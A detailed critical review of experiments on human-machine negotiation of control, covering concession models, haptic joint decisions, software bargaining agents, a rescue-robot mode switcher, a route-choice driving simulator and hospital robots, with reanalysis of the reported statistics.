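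Rothfuß fitted both models separately to each of the 62 disputes, from 16 people, in which a participant had conceded at least twice. For each dispute he found the largest gap between a concession's modelled and actual times. These gaps averaged 420 milliseconds for the negotiation model and 417 for the war of attrition.

| | Negotiation model | War of attrition |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters fitted to each dispute | 1 | 2 |
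| Error that the fitting minimised | Utility | Time |
| Average largest timing error | 0.42 s | 0.42 s |
| Standard deviation | 0.98 s | 0.54 s |
| Worst dispute | 7.3 s | 4.8 s |

Rothfuß concluded that both models are suitable for describing how people concede. He argued that the average errors are within human reaction time, about two or three seconds in driving tasks, and so could be noise from operating the interface.

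This fit is weaker support than it seems, because each curve had only two or three points to match. The war of attrition model has two adjustable parameters, which is usually enough to fit a curve through two points, whatever produced them. In one dispute, the fitted model missed the participant's timing by 55 nanoseconds. No theory of human behaviour is that accurate, so the small error shows only that the curve was flexible enough to fit the data.

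The negotiation model has one adjustable parameter, so a good fit is slightly stronger evidence for it. It also matched the timing as well as its rival did, even though Rothfuß fitted it to utilities, not times. On this evidence, it is the simpler description.

The 62 disputes are about one in nine of the 576 that the 24 participants played in the first part. Rothfuß discarded disputes that ended without agreement and those in which a participant made only a single offer at the beginning or end. People who refused to concede, or who conceded once at the last moment, therefore contributed little or nothing to the average error, although they would be the hardest for a negotiating car to deal with.

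Reaction time is a lenient standard too, because it measures how long people take to respond to something unexpected, whereas the participants could watch the time run out and plan their clicks. An allowance of two or three seconds is also large in a dispute that lasts only 12 seconds.

It would be better to compare the models' errors with that of a simpler model, but Rothfuß did not report one. Suppose a person with utilities of 7, 5, 3 and 1 concedes at 10.6 and 11.4 seconds. A rule that ignores utilities and predicts every concession at 11 seconds is wrong by 0.4 seconds each time, about the average error of the two models. The concession formula with a rate of 0.12 comes within a tenth of a second of both times. The formula might therefore have been more accurate than a simpler model, but the reported errors alone are not enough to tell.

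*Negotiation Behaviors in Agent-Based Negotiation Support Systems* (2009) extended a similar approach. It modelled people's bids with an exponential curve and used the bids to predict their reservation values, the worst terms they would accept.

### One cost function for several disputes

Rothfuß tested whether the war of attrition model carries over from one kind of dispute to another. In the theory, a person's thresholds change with what they stand to lose, but the disagreement cost rises in the same way every time, so one cost function should fit all sets of utilities. Rothfuß fitted cost functions to progressively larger groups of disputes, using the five types in which both sides could concede.

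| Disputes sharing one cost function | Average largest error | Worst error |
|---|---|---|
| One person, one type of dispute | 0.67 s | 6.7 s |
| One person, all five types | 3.6 s | 9.3 s |
| Everyone, all five types | 4.4 s | 9.0 s |

The error grows more than fivefold when one function has to cover all of a person's disputes. Suppose the prediction were simply 6 seconds for every concession. If people were equally likely to concede at any moment, the largest error would average 3 seconds in disputes with one concession and 4 seconds in disputes with two, and it could never exceed 6 seconds. The fitted war-of-attrition model misses by about 4 seconds on average, and sometimes by 9, so it is no better than this constant guess.

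Most of the increase appears within a single person's behaviour. Using one function for everyone instead of one for each person adds only 0.8 seconds, a difference that was not statistically significant. Rothfuß took the result as a reason for the automation to adapt to each person, but an automation adapted to its driver would still predict poorly if it used a cost function from one kind of dispute in another.

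The fitted cost functions also varied greatly in shape. Rothfuß used the form c(t) = θ₁·t^θ₂, and the exponent θ₂ ranged from nearly 0 to 14.5. When θ₂ is near 0, almost all the cost arises at the start. When it is 14.5, the cost at half time is less than a ten-thousandth of its final value. Such variety is hard to reconcile with the model's assumption of a shared, known cost. Participants lost nothing by waiting, apart from the risk of missing the deadline, so the fitted costs may not correspond to anything they felt.

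### Do the utilities matter?

Rothfuß tested whether each person's concession rate in the negotiation model stayed the same when the situation changed. The rate did not change significantly for 19 of 23 people when their own utilities changed, or for 18 of 22 when the program's utilities changed. A stable rate would be useful because the automation could learn it in one dispute and apply it in the next.

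However, each type of dispute occurred only three times in the first part, so each person's test compared at most nine disputes and could detect only large differences. If nobody's rate had changed, about one person in 20 would have shown a significant change by chance. Four people did in each test, which suggests that some people responded.

If a person's rate is stable, the formula also predicts that they will wait longer to give way when their second choice is much worse than their favourite. The table compares this prediction with a person who ignores utilities and always gives way at 11.5 seconds.

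| Utility of second choice (favourite is 7) | Predicted concession at a rate of 0.2 | Rate fitted to a concession at 11.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8.4 s | 0.02 |
| 5 | 9.6 s | 0.04 |
| 3 | 11.1 s | 0.10 |

The person who ignores utilities has a fitted rate close to zero in every case. Small variations in timing would easily hide the differences, since giving way at 11.2 instead of 11.9 seconds changes the rate in the middle row from 0.01 to 0.06. Someone who does not follow the formula at all could therefore have a "stable" rate according to the significance test. Rothfuß saw no clear effect of the utilities on when people made their offers, which counts against the formula for at least some participants.

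Participants also had a good reason to wait. In all five types of dispute in which both sides could concede, the program offered the participant's second choice after either 8 or 10 seconds. A participant who waited until 11 seconds and then clicked the best option on offer would get their second choice every time, and could not do better by conceding earlier. The average rate of 0.2 may therefore partly reflect a sensible response to this particular program.

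Rothfuß later observed that participants often just reacted to the program's offers shortly before the deadline, so no real negotiation took place. He recommended starting the countdown only after the person has named a first choice. That would ensure the person took part but would not give them a reason to concede early.

### Two people on one handle

Clicking a button shows only which option a person will accept, but when two people hold the same object, each can also feel how hard the other is pushing. Pezzulo, Roche and Saint-Bauzel (2021), in *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing*, studied how pairs settle disagreements by feeling each other's push.

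Each person briefly saw two displays of striped patches and moved a handle left or right to indicate which display contained an odd patch. If the two people disagreed, motors linked their handles so that they moved together, and the pair had to move them to a joint answer. They could not see or speak to each other. A bar on the screen warned them when they were pushing too hard, to discourage them from settling the disagreement by force.

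Joint decisions took 2.9 seconds on average, compared with nearly 14 seconds in an earlier study in which pairs talked. Pezzulo and colleagues explained the results with a model in which each person's opinion counts in proportion to their confidence. If s₁ and s₂ measure how reliably each person can tell the displays apart, the model predicts that the pair's sensitivity is

s_pair = (s₁ + s₂)/√2

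A pair with sensitivities of 1 and 0.8 should reach 1.27, which is better than either alone. A pair with sensitivities of 1 and 0.3 should reach only 0.92, so the better observer would do better alone. Working together should help only when the weaker observer's sensitivity is more than about 0.4 times the stronger's. The recorded pairs followed this pattern, which was not predicted by models in which pairs tossed a coin or learned to rely on their more accurate member. Equal control of the handle therefore improved decisions only when the two people had similar ability.

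The person who moved first got their way in about two thirds of disagreements. Once the handle had moved 5 per cent of the way to one side, its direction predicted the final choice 88.5 per cent of the time. People who got their way also pushed harder, with peak forces averaging 0.75 newtons against their partners' 0.43. Most disagreements were largely settled early, whereas participants in the concession study held out until near the end.

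The difference probably arises because both members of a pair wanted the correct answer, so neither had anything to gain by holding out against a more certain partner. In the four-route dispute, however, a driver who learns that the automation strongly prefers D still prefers A. The handle experiment is therefore a better guide to disputes about facts, such as whether there is a lorry ahead, than to disputes about preferences.

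Joint decisions took about two seconds longer than individual ones, and Pezzulo and colleagues argue that this shows the pairs negotiated instead of just following whoever moved first. But some of the extra time may come from the second that pairs had to hold the handle still to confirm a joint answer. The researchers also inferred confidence from the pairs' accuracy and movements without asking people how sure they were.

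In *Action-based confidence sharing and collective decision making* (Coucke, Heinrich and colleagues, 2024), groups of two to four people privately recorded an answer and their confidence in it, then slid their fingers across a shared touchscreen until they all reached the same target. More confident people were more likely to get their way, especially in small groups, and confident people with the right answer headed for it fastest. But only 11 of the 44 groups were more accurate than their best member, and having members of similar ability did not significantly help. Movement seems to convey confidence reliably, but whether it improves decisions is less certain.

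Feeling a partner's forces can also make people work harder. Groten (2011), in *Haptic Human-Robot Collaboration*, had 12 pairs move a virtual object along a path that was the same for both people. When they could feel each other's forces, their average effort more than doubled and their accuracy rose slightly, though neither difference was statistically significant. According to Oguz, Kucukyilmaz and colleagues (2012), in *Supporting Negotiation Behavior with Haptics-Enabled Human-Computer Interfaces*, Groten's team also found that using touch to negotiate intentions improved pairs' performance but increased their effort.

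### A computer that pushes back

Oguz and colleagues replaced one of the two people with a computer and gave the two sides conflicting interests. In the game, the person and the computer each steer a ball along a lane, avoiding obstacles and collecting coins. Virtual springs connect both balls to a third ball in the middle lane, and any coin it collects counts for both players. In 41 of the 45 layouts, one player had to give up the coin in their own lane for the middle ball to reach its coin.

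The computer used one of three strategies: usually giving way, usually taking its own coin, or playing a version of tit-for-tat that cooperated at first and could retaliate after the person had refused to help. Twenty-four people played against all three without knowing which was which. Half could feel the forces through the steering device, and the other half could only see and hear the game.

The two players' combined score was highest with tit-for-tat and lowest when the computer usually gave way. This result follows from the rules of the game. Suppose the coins in the outer lanes are worth 20 each and the middle coin is worth 1. When the computer gives way, it gives up its own coin, so the person gets 21 and the computer 1, a total of 22. If both had taken their own coins, the total would have been 40.

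The tit-for-tat program retaliated only when the outer coins were together worth at least twice the middle one, so it avoided some wasteful concessions that the more generous strategy made. Its success may therefore be due as much to this condition as to reciprocity. Testing a version without the condition would show how much reciprocity contributed.

People who could feel the forces told all three strategies apart. Those without this force feedback did not reliably distinguish tit-for-tat from giving way when rating how much the computer had worked against them. On a seven-point scale, participants with force feedback rated touch 6.33 and vision 5.25 for recognising the computer's behaviour. A driver might likewise notice resistance through the steering wheel more readily than on a screen.

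### Bargaining with software

The largest trials involve buying and selling. Vahidov, Kersten and Yu, in *Human-Agent Negotiations*, had people negotiate with a software agent over two days to buy a mobile phone plan. The plan had either five or ten terms to settle, such as price and data. Some agents conceded late, others conceded early, and two other types switched from one pattern to the other partway through. Buyers could walk away at any time.

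The table compares the agents that conceded late with those that conceded early. Utilities run from 0 to 100, and a failed negotiation counts as zero in the last two rows.

| | Agent concedes late | Agent concedes early |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations ending in agreement | 54% | 87% |
| Agent's utility when they agreed | 74 | 47 |
| Buyer's utility when they agreed | 13 | 38 |
| Agent's utility over all negotiations | 40 | 41 |
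| Buyer's utility over all negotiations | 7 | 33 |

An agent that held out got much better deals, but it lost so many that it gained nothing overall. The buyers did far worse. Holding out gave the agent a small advantage when there were five terms to settle (47 against 41) but a clear disadvantage when there were ten (30 against 39). Vahidov and colleagues attribute the drop in agreements to the greater mental effort of a complex negotiation.

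These figures cover only 368 of the 754 participants, because the researchers left out everyone who had made just one offer, to exclude people who had not taken the task seriously. But some of those left out may have given up after a tough opening offer or quickly accepted a good one, so the true agreement rates could be different.

Earlier trials gave similar results. In Vahidov, Kersten and Saade (2014), *An experimental study of software agent negotiations with humans*, agents sold computers. Those that conceded late again got the best terms, while those that conceded early made the most deals. Most types of agent also did better than human sellers. In another trial, summarised in the same paper, each buyer negotiated with three sellers at once, and the late-conceding agents won no contracts.

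### When holding out pays

In both the coin game and the sales trials, holding out got a side better terms and left the other with worse ones, but the results differ on whether giving way helps the two sides together. In the coin game, players who failed to cooperate still collected their own coins, so too much giving way could waste points. In the sales trials, a failed negotiation was worth nothing to either side, and an agent that gave way early prevented many failures. A route dispute is more like the sales trials if the car must stop when there is no agreement, and more like the coin game if each side has an acceptable fallback.

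The sales trials assigned buyers to agents at random, so they also show that people respond strongly to how stubborn their partner is. This does not contradict the concession study, in which the program's rate was always 1. To test whether people reacted to the program, that study varied only the program's utilities, which changed the timing of its offers by a few seconds. It did not test how a driver would respond to automation with a much lower rate.

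People's earlier concessions may also matter. In two experiments, *Concession patterns in dyadic negotiations* (2025) found that larger concessions made people more assertive afterwards when one side's gain was the other's loss, but not when both sides could gain by trading one issue for another. The concession formula does not account for this effect. The survey *Human-Agent Decision-making* makes the broader point that social and psychological factors keep people from following the strategies that game theory prescribes.

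Individuals differed in several of these experiments. The Max Planck Institute for Dynamics and Self-Organization's *How coordination emerges during real-time social interaction* reports that pairs who interacted in real time settled into stable roles, some cooperative, some competitive and some in between. Because of such differences, an average concession rate may describe few drivers.

Rothfuß nevertheless suggests 0.2 as a starting rate for the automation, so that its behaviour seems human, and expects it to adapt from there. If the driver had the same rate in the four-route dispute, the two would keep disagreeing until 11.1 seconds, less than a second before the deadline.

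## Controlled experiments: people working with automation that negotiates

A model that only roughly describes how people concede could still be a good basis for designing a machine. The practical test is whether people do better with automation that negotiates than with automation that leads, follows or overrides them. Rothfuß ran two experiments on this, one with a simulated rescue robot and one in a driving simulator.

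### Who steers the rescue robot

Rothfuß carried out the robot experiment with the Extreme Robotics Lab at the University of Birmingham. An operator had to get a wheeled robot through a simulated disaster site of about 720 square metres as quickly as possible without hitting anything. The robot could drive itself, or the operator could steer it with a joypad while watching video from its camera. Either the operator or a program called a switcher could start a change between the two modes, an arrangement known as mixed-initiative control.

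The experiment started from an existing switcher from *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019), which compares the robot's movement with what a route planner would do and calculates an error between 0 and 1. If the error is too large, the switcher changes the mode at once and sounds an alarm. The operator can change it back just as abruptly. The design assumes that operators are always willing to take or hand over control, which is false when they have a good reason to leave the planned path. The 2019 paper suggested replacing this "aggressive override" with negotiation.

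The site had six areas, two of which were meant to provoke a conflict.

| Area | What happens | What each side wants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robot drives itself along an easy stretch | Neither has a reason to change mode |
| 2 | Noise in the laser scanner slows the robot for 15 seconds | The operator wants to steer, and the switcher has no reason to resist |
| 3 | The operator sees a casualty and must inspect three red balls nearby | The operator wants to steer to the balls, but the switcher treats the detour as an error and wants the robot to drive |
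| 4 | The operator has to add three-digit numbers for 15 seconds | Both want the robot to drive |
| 5 | The operator sees another casualty with three balls | The same conflict as in area 3 |
| 6 | The robot reaches its destination | The run ends |

Near the balls, the operator could see some obstacles that the robot's sensors could not detect, so a sudden switch to self-driving there could cause a collision.

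Rothfuß's version kept the error measure but made the switcher negotiate each change. It values the current mode at 1 minus the error and the other mode at a constant 0.8, so it asks for a change when the error exceeds 0.2. In a dispute, it follows the concession formula with a limit of four seconds. If Δ is the difference in value between the modes and e is the concession rate, it gives way after

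t = 4 · Δ^e

If e is 0.2 and the operator's detour in area 3 produces an error of 0.5, steering is worth 0.5 and self-driving 0.8, so the switcher concedes after 3.1 seconds. Even with the maximum error of 1, it concedes after 3.8 seconds. Because Δ can't exceed 0.8, the switcher can delay an operator who refuses to concede by less than four seconds, but it can't overrule them.

### Fewer collisions during disputes

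Ten experienced robot operators took part. After ten minutes of training, each drove through the site once with each switcher. Half used the overriding switcher first, so that practice would not favour either one.

Because the sample was small, Rothfuß reported averages without significance tests. But he also published each person's results, which are enough for a paired t-test comparing each operator's two runs. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the switchers were equivalent.

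| Average per run | Overriding switcher | Negotiating switcher | Operators who did better with negotiation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to destination | 238.4 s | 231.4 s | 6 of 10 | 0.15 |
| Collisions | 1.8 | 0.8 | 7 of 10 | 0.004 |
| Disputes | 8.7 | 7.1 | 9 of 10 | 0.03 |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 51.7 | 38.8 | 8 of 10 | 0.08 |

Only the difference in collisions remains significant after a standard correction for four tests. The other three operators had the same number of collisions with both switchers, so nobody had more with negotiation. The time saving could easily be due to chance, since the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 3 seconds lost to 17 seconds saved. Workload varied widely between people, and one operator's score rose from 19 to 47 with negotiation.

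Rothfuß also recorded when the collisions happened. Of the 18 collisions with the overriding switcher, 12 occurred during a conflict over control, whereas only one of the eight with the negotiating switcher occurred during a negotiation. The number of collisions at other times was almost the same, six with the overriding switcher and seven with the negotiating one. This supports his explanation that operators cannot concentrate on obstacles while they are fighting a switcher for control, and that the robot's unwanted movements make matters worse.

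The fall in disputes is harder to interpret because disputes were counted differently for the two switchers. With the overriding switcher, a dispute was a mode change that the other side reversed. With the negotiating switcher, it was a successful negotiation that Rothfuß judged to have avoided such a conflict. Operators still had about seven negotiations per run, although only two areas were meant to cause conflict. Settling one dispute evidently did not prevent the next, and one operator complained of having to state the same preference repeatedly while looking for the balls.

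Eight of the ten found the overriding switcher more intrusive. Five found the negotiating switcher more intuitive, and four the overriding one. At least four wanted more immediate influence, for example instant control whenever they asked for it. They did not always get it because the formula can delay the handover. If the robot is driving perfectly and the operator asks to take over, Δ is 0.2, and with a rate of 0.2 the operator has to wait 2.9 seconds.

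The improvement may not require negotiation. The new switcher also delayed each change and displayed each side's preference, so a four-second warning with a veto might have worked just as well. *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (2022) tested a switcher that used information about the operator and a hierarchy of priorities instead of negotiating. This switcher also significantly reduced conflicts and collisions compared with the overriding switcher. Only a direct comparison of the negotiating and hierarchical switchers could show which is better.

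### Four designs for one car

The second experiment compared four ways to choose a car's route. It is reported in Rothfuß's thesis and in a journal article, *Human-Machine Cooperative Decision Making Outperforms Individualism and Autonomy* (Rothfus, Worner and colleagues, 2023). Thirty-three people took part, 27 men and 6 women, with an average age of 29. Each sat in a driving simulator while the car drove itself through a street grid of 12 by 8 junctions. At each junction, the driver and the automation had to choose whether to turn left, go straight on or turn right.

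Slower traffic caused delays that depended on the type of vehicle ahead. A car added 3.6 seconds, which Rothfuß called one step. A van added two steps, a bus four and a lorry eight. Participants had to reach the opposite corner of the grid as quickly as possible, and the automation had the same aim.

Rothfuß split the information as in the four-route dispute, so the driver could see only the traffic at the next junction, while the automation had data on the whole grid. Participants knew that the automation's data on the next junction was sometimes false. The fastest route passed through 17 junctions, and the automation had false data at six of them.

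Suppose the car comes to two junctions with the following delays, measured in steps. At the second junction, the automation has no information about a lorry on the left.

| Junction and direction | Delay the driver sees | Delay further on | True total | Automation's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, left | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| First, straight on | 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| First, right | 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
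| Second, left | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Second, straight on | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Second, right | 4 | 5 | 9 | 9 |

If the driver leads and relies only on visible traffic, the vehicle goes straight on at both junctions and loses 16 steps. If the automation leads, the vehicle turns right and then left, losing 13. The best route, right and then straight on, would lose only nine, but it requires the driver to give way at the first junction and the automation to give way at the second.

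Each junction began with a three-second countdown. The driver then had to name a direction before the automation showed its preference, because in the earlier concession study many people had waited for the program's offers. The two sides had up to nine seconds to agree, using a touchscreen and a display projected in front of the driver. The four designs differed in what the automation did if it and the driver disagreed.

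| Design | What the automation does | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Human leads | Accepts the driver's choice without resistance | Driver |
| Automation leads | Carries out its own choice | Automation |
| Negotiation | Lowers its demands as the deadline approaches and adapts to the driver | Driver |
| War of attrition | Gives way at a time that depends on what it would lose | Automation |

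Every participant drove with all four designs, in an order that varied from person to person, without being told which was which. Rothfuß used the same grid each time but rotated the map so that people would not recognise it.

### Less delay and more satisfied drivers

Drivers lost significantly less time with negotiation and with the war of attrition than with either fixed leader. Time lost did not differ significantly between negotiation and the war of attrition.

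Rothfuß used the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the results and checks whether some designs tend to rank higher than others. Dividing the test statistic, H, by one less than the number of drives gives the share of the variation in ranks that the type of design accounts for, which is a measure of effect size. The table compares the two designs that could concede with the two fixed leaders, over 132 drives.

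| Measure | H | Share of variation in ranks | Which designs did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra travel time | 72.1 | 55% | Those that could concede |
| Satisfaction with the cooperation | 83.8 | 64% | Those that could concede |
| Reliability of the automation | 52.5 | 40% | Those that could concede |
| Intuitiveness | 24.2 | 18% | Those that could concede |
| Transparency | 7.6 | 6% | Fixed leaders |

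The effect on travel time is large. If we picked one drive at random from each group, the drive with the conceding design would have the shorter delay about nine times out of ten.

The travel-time statistics contain an error, however. When Rothfuß compared all four designs separately, he reported an H of 64.8, which is lower than the 72.1 for the two pairs. Splitting the same results into smaller groups can never lower H, so at least one figure must be wrong. He may have swapped the two figures. If so, the share falls from 55 to 49 per cent, which is still a large effect.

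His account of the fixed-leader designs is also inconsistent. He writes that their travel times did not differ significantly and takes this as a sign that the automation-led design was a reasonable comparison. But his pairwise test gives p = 0.042, which is significant by the standard he used. The main result does not depend on this, because both conceding designs also outperformed the human-led design.

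The tests also treat the 132 drives as if they came from different people, although each person drove four times. This usually makes real differences harder to detect, so it is unlikely to have created the effect.

Drivers found both conceding designs significantly less transparent than a car that always obeyed them, but not significantly less transparent than one that always overruled them. The first result is unsurprising, since a driver who leads always knows what the car will do.

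Satisfaction may have more to do with speed than with being treated as a partner. After every junction, the screen showed how much time the choice had added compared with the best one. People were more satisfied after faster drives, with an average correlation of −0.81 between satisfaction and extra travel time. Hiding the time difference would help separate the two explanations. But participants also commented on the automation's manner. They called the leading automation "too dominant", criticised the obedient one for "taking no responsibility", and noticed a "will to compromise" in the designs that could concede.

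### Negotiation or pooled information?

Rothfuß concluded that deciding as equals outperforms leaving the decision to either the person or the machine. But when one side always decided, it left some of the information unused, so any procedure that combined both sides' information might have saved time. The experiment does not separate the benefit of negotiating from the benefit of pooling information.

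Drivers in the simulator had no way to tell the automation about a lorry or to learn from it about delays further on, so each side had to infer what the other knew from the other's choices. At the first junction in the example, the automation requests a right turn behind a bus although the road straight ahead looks clear. A driver can reasonably infer that going straight on leads to worse delays later. At the second, the automation requests a left turn behind a lorry. The driver knows that the automation's local data may be false and so has a reason to insist on going straight on.

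How long the automation held out was a poor indicator of how much time was at stake, because Rothfuß rescaled the automation's utilities at every junction so that the best direction was worth 1 and the worst 0. Its second choice was worth 0.5 whether it expected delays of 0, 1 and 2 steps or 0, 5 and 10 steps. In both cases, at its initial concession rate of 0.3 and with the full nine seconds available, the negotiating automation would offer its second choice after 7.3 seconds.

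Knowing which direction the automation preferred therefore probably helped drivers more than its persistence did, and a car can display that direction without negotiating. Rothfuß says that the automation in the human-led design might have proposed a direction, but doesn't say how often drivers saw a proposal or had time to act on it. If drivers regularly saw proposals in time to act on them, their slower drives would be evidence that resistance makes people take advice more seriously. Otherwise, the human-led design was at a disadvantage because its drivers had less information.

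Several control conditions could distinguish these explanations:

| Control condition | What equally fast drives would suggest |
|---|---|
| The driver leads and sees the automation's estimated delay for each direction | Sharing the data is enough |
| The driver leads and sees only the automation's preferred direction | A recommendation is enough |
| The driver reports the visible traffic and a computer picks the fastest direction | Neither side needs to negotiate |
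| The automation objects for a random time and then gives way | The pause gives drivers time to reconsider |

The first of these would be the most informative, because it keeps the human as leader and gives the driver the missing information. If negotiation still led to faster drives, some of the improvement would have come from the negotiation itself. Rothfuß left out decision-support systems because he thought the choices were too clear for such support to help. That seems mistaken for a driver who cannot see a 12-step delay beyond the next junction.

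Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, used a computer to combine people's judgements with those of language models, giving more weight to more confident judgements. The combined judgements could outperform those of either people or models alone, without any negotiation. Confidence would be less reliable in the simulator, where the automation could not detect which of its data was false.

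### What the driving experiment leaves open

The driver and the automation had the same goal, the fastest route, so they disagreed only about facts, as did the pairs who shared a handle. The experiment provides little evidence about how well negotiation would settle a conflict of preferences, such as the four-route dispute. The robot experiment comes closer to such a conflict, because the operator's goal was to inspect the balls while the switcher's was to keep to the planned path. But the inspection was part of the operator's assigned task, and the switcher had no information about it.

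Rothfuß also chose a task in which neither side could always outperform the other. He needed this condition to study cooperation, but it favours designs that let both sides contribute. If the automation in the example had known about the lorry, it would have made the best choice at both junctions, and every concession to a driver who disagreed would have lost time.

Research on other tasks suggests that this condition matters. Neuroscience News' *When Human-AI Teams Thrive and When They Don't* reports that, across hundreds of studies, AI alone outperformed human-AI teams at making decisions. According to MIT Sloan, teams did better on average than either partner alone when the people were better than the AI. For example, people classified images of birds correctly 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Malone, one of the researchers, suggests that people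 who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

It is also unclear how much it mattered who had the final say. The driver had it in the negotiation design and the automation had it in the war of attrition, yet travel times did not differ significantly. One possible reason is that most disputes ended before the deadline. Rothfuß had recommended measuring how often each side concedes, but for this experiment he reports neither that figure nor the number of disputes that reached the deadline.

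The stakes were low, since a wrong turn only delayed the driver by some seconds and could not cause a crash. Drivers had at most three options and no other task, and the session lasted an hour or less. In theory, a driver can always win against the negotiating automation by waiting, but people may need weeks of driving to discover this and make a habit of it. Tired or distracted drivers might also miss the automation's objections.

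Negotiating didn't add any travel time either, because the car was approaching the junction anyway. The questionnaire asked how strenuous each drive had been, but Rothfuß did not report the answers, which would have helped to weigh the time saved against the effort of negotiating at every junction. Rothfuß and colleagues conclude that it "may be beneficial" to design machines as equal partners, a more cautious claim than their title suggests.

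### The hospital robot

The evidence is weaker for the robot that negotiates its path with a hospital patient, because Schneider and colleagues have tested it only in simulation. The robot and the patient were on average 57 centimetres apart when the patient never yielded and 46 centimetres apart when the patient yielded readily. The simulation had no moving obstacles and did not include a robot that always led or always followed, so it does not show whether patients would be better off if the lead shifted between them and the robot.

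In the original design, a steady pull might never have made the robot yield. Schneider, Straky and colleagues (2024), in *Reacting on human stubbornness in human-machine trajectory planning*, changed this by estimating stubbornness from the strength of the force. For sideways movement, the estimate is

stubbornness = (F/F_max) · (1 − d/d_max)

where F is the sideways force and d is the difference between the turn the patient last asked for and the turn the robot is making. The robot makes the same calculation for forward speed and combines the two.

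A steady pull now counts, but the second factor lowers the estimated stubbornness as the robot departs further from what the person wants. Schneider and colleagues assume the opposite, that people become more stubborn as this happens. If a patient pulls sideways with full force and the robot turns as far as possible from what the patient wants, d equals d_max and the estimated stubbornness is zero, so the robot has no reason to give way.

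Their simulation could not have tested how a patient would respond to this. The simulated patient pushes the robot to avoid a puddle, but the force does not change in response to what the robot does. A real patient whose robot kept heading for the puddle would probably push harder, let go or stop walking.

Later work from the same institute also relied on simulation. Schneider, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Trajectory Planning through Negotiation for a Stand-Up Aid*, applied the method to a device that helps people get out of bed. Simulated users needed less effort with negotiation than with a method in which a person's force bends the device's planned path. *Consideration of communication in human–machine interaction for cooperative trajectory planning* (2025) simulated three ways for a person and a robot to communicate their intended paths, and the two reached agreement with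 all three. Neither result shows whether a person recovering from an operation could use the method comfortably.

### Later trials with people

No other group appears to have repeated either of Rothfuß's experiments. The Birmingham and Karlsruhe groups kept working together on switching control. *Experimental Evaluation of Model Predictive Mixed-Initiative Variable Autonomy Systems* (Ramesh, Braun and colleagues, 2023) evaluated switchers that use predictive models. Other recent trials address parts of the question but do not compare negotiation with a fixed leader.

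The system closest to the hospital robot is a walking-support robot that moves in front of its user. *A Shared-Control Framework for A Human-Robot Front-Following Behavior* (Moustris, 2026) reports field trials in which real users walked more naturally with the robot's assistance than with a version that had no intelligent features. Early observations also suggested that the assistance might reduce mental effort. In some situations, the person and the robot exchanged the roles of leader and follower. This is encouraging for designs with changing roles, but the comparison tested intelligent assistance as a whole, so it doesn't show that negotiated authority caused the benefit.

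Equal authority may not lead to equal influence, even between people. Liu (2025) had pairs work together under five conditions that varied what they could feel through touch. Feeling the partner improved coordination, but the pairs settled into leader and follower roles even though both people had the same information and mechanical leverage. If a car and its driver have equal authority, one of them might still usually lead. Liu's pairs were cooperating on the same task, whereas De Vicariis (2026), in *Haptic Coupling to Negotiate Motion Plans*, studies pairs whose plans conflict and varies whether those plans demand equal physical effort.

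People and robots can also negotiate by talking. *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a robot that uses natural language to agree with a person on who does what. Both can propose, accept or decline requests. In the driving simulator, a driver could only press a button for another direction. With language, the driver could mention the lorry on the left, and the automation could correct its data instead of keeping to its own direction for several seconds.

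Negotiated authority is still mostly a proposal for AI agents that use software tools on a person's behalf. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests that rules from research on shared control could determine when such an agent acts, asks for information, seeks permission or hands back control. These rules would have to account for whether an action can be undone and whether the person is available to answer. The paper also says that agents should still respect the limits their users have chosen as they become more autonomous.
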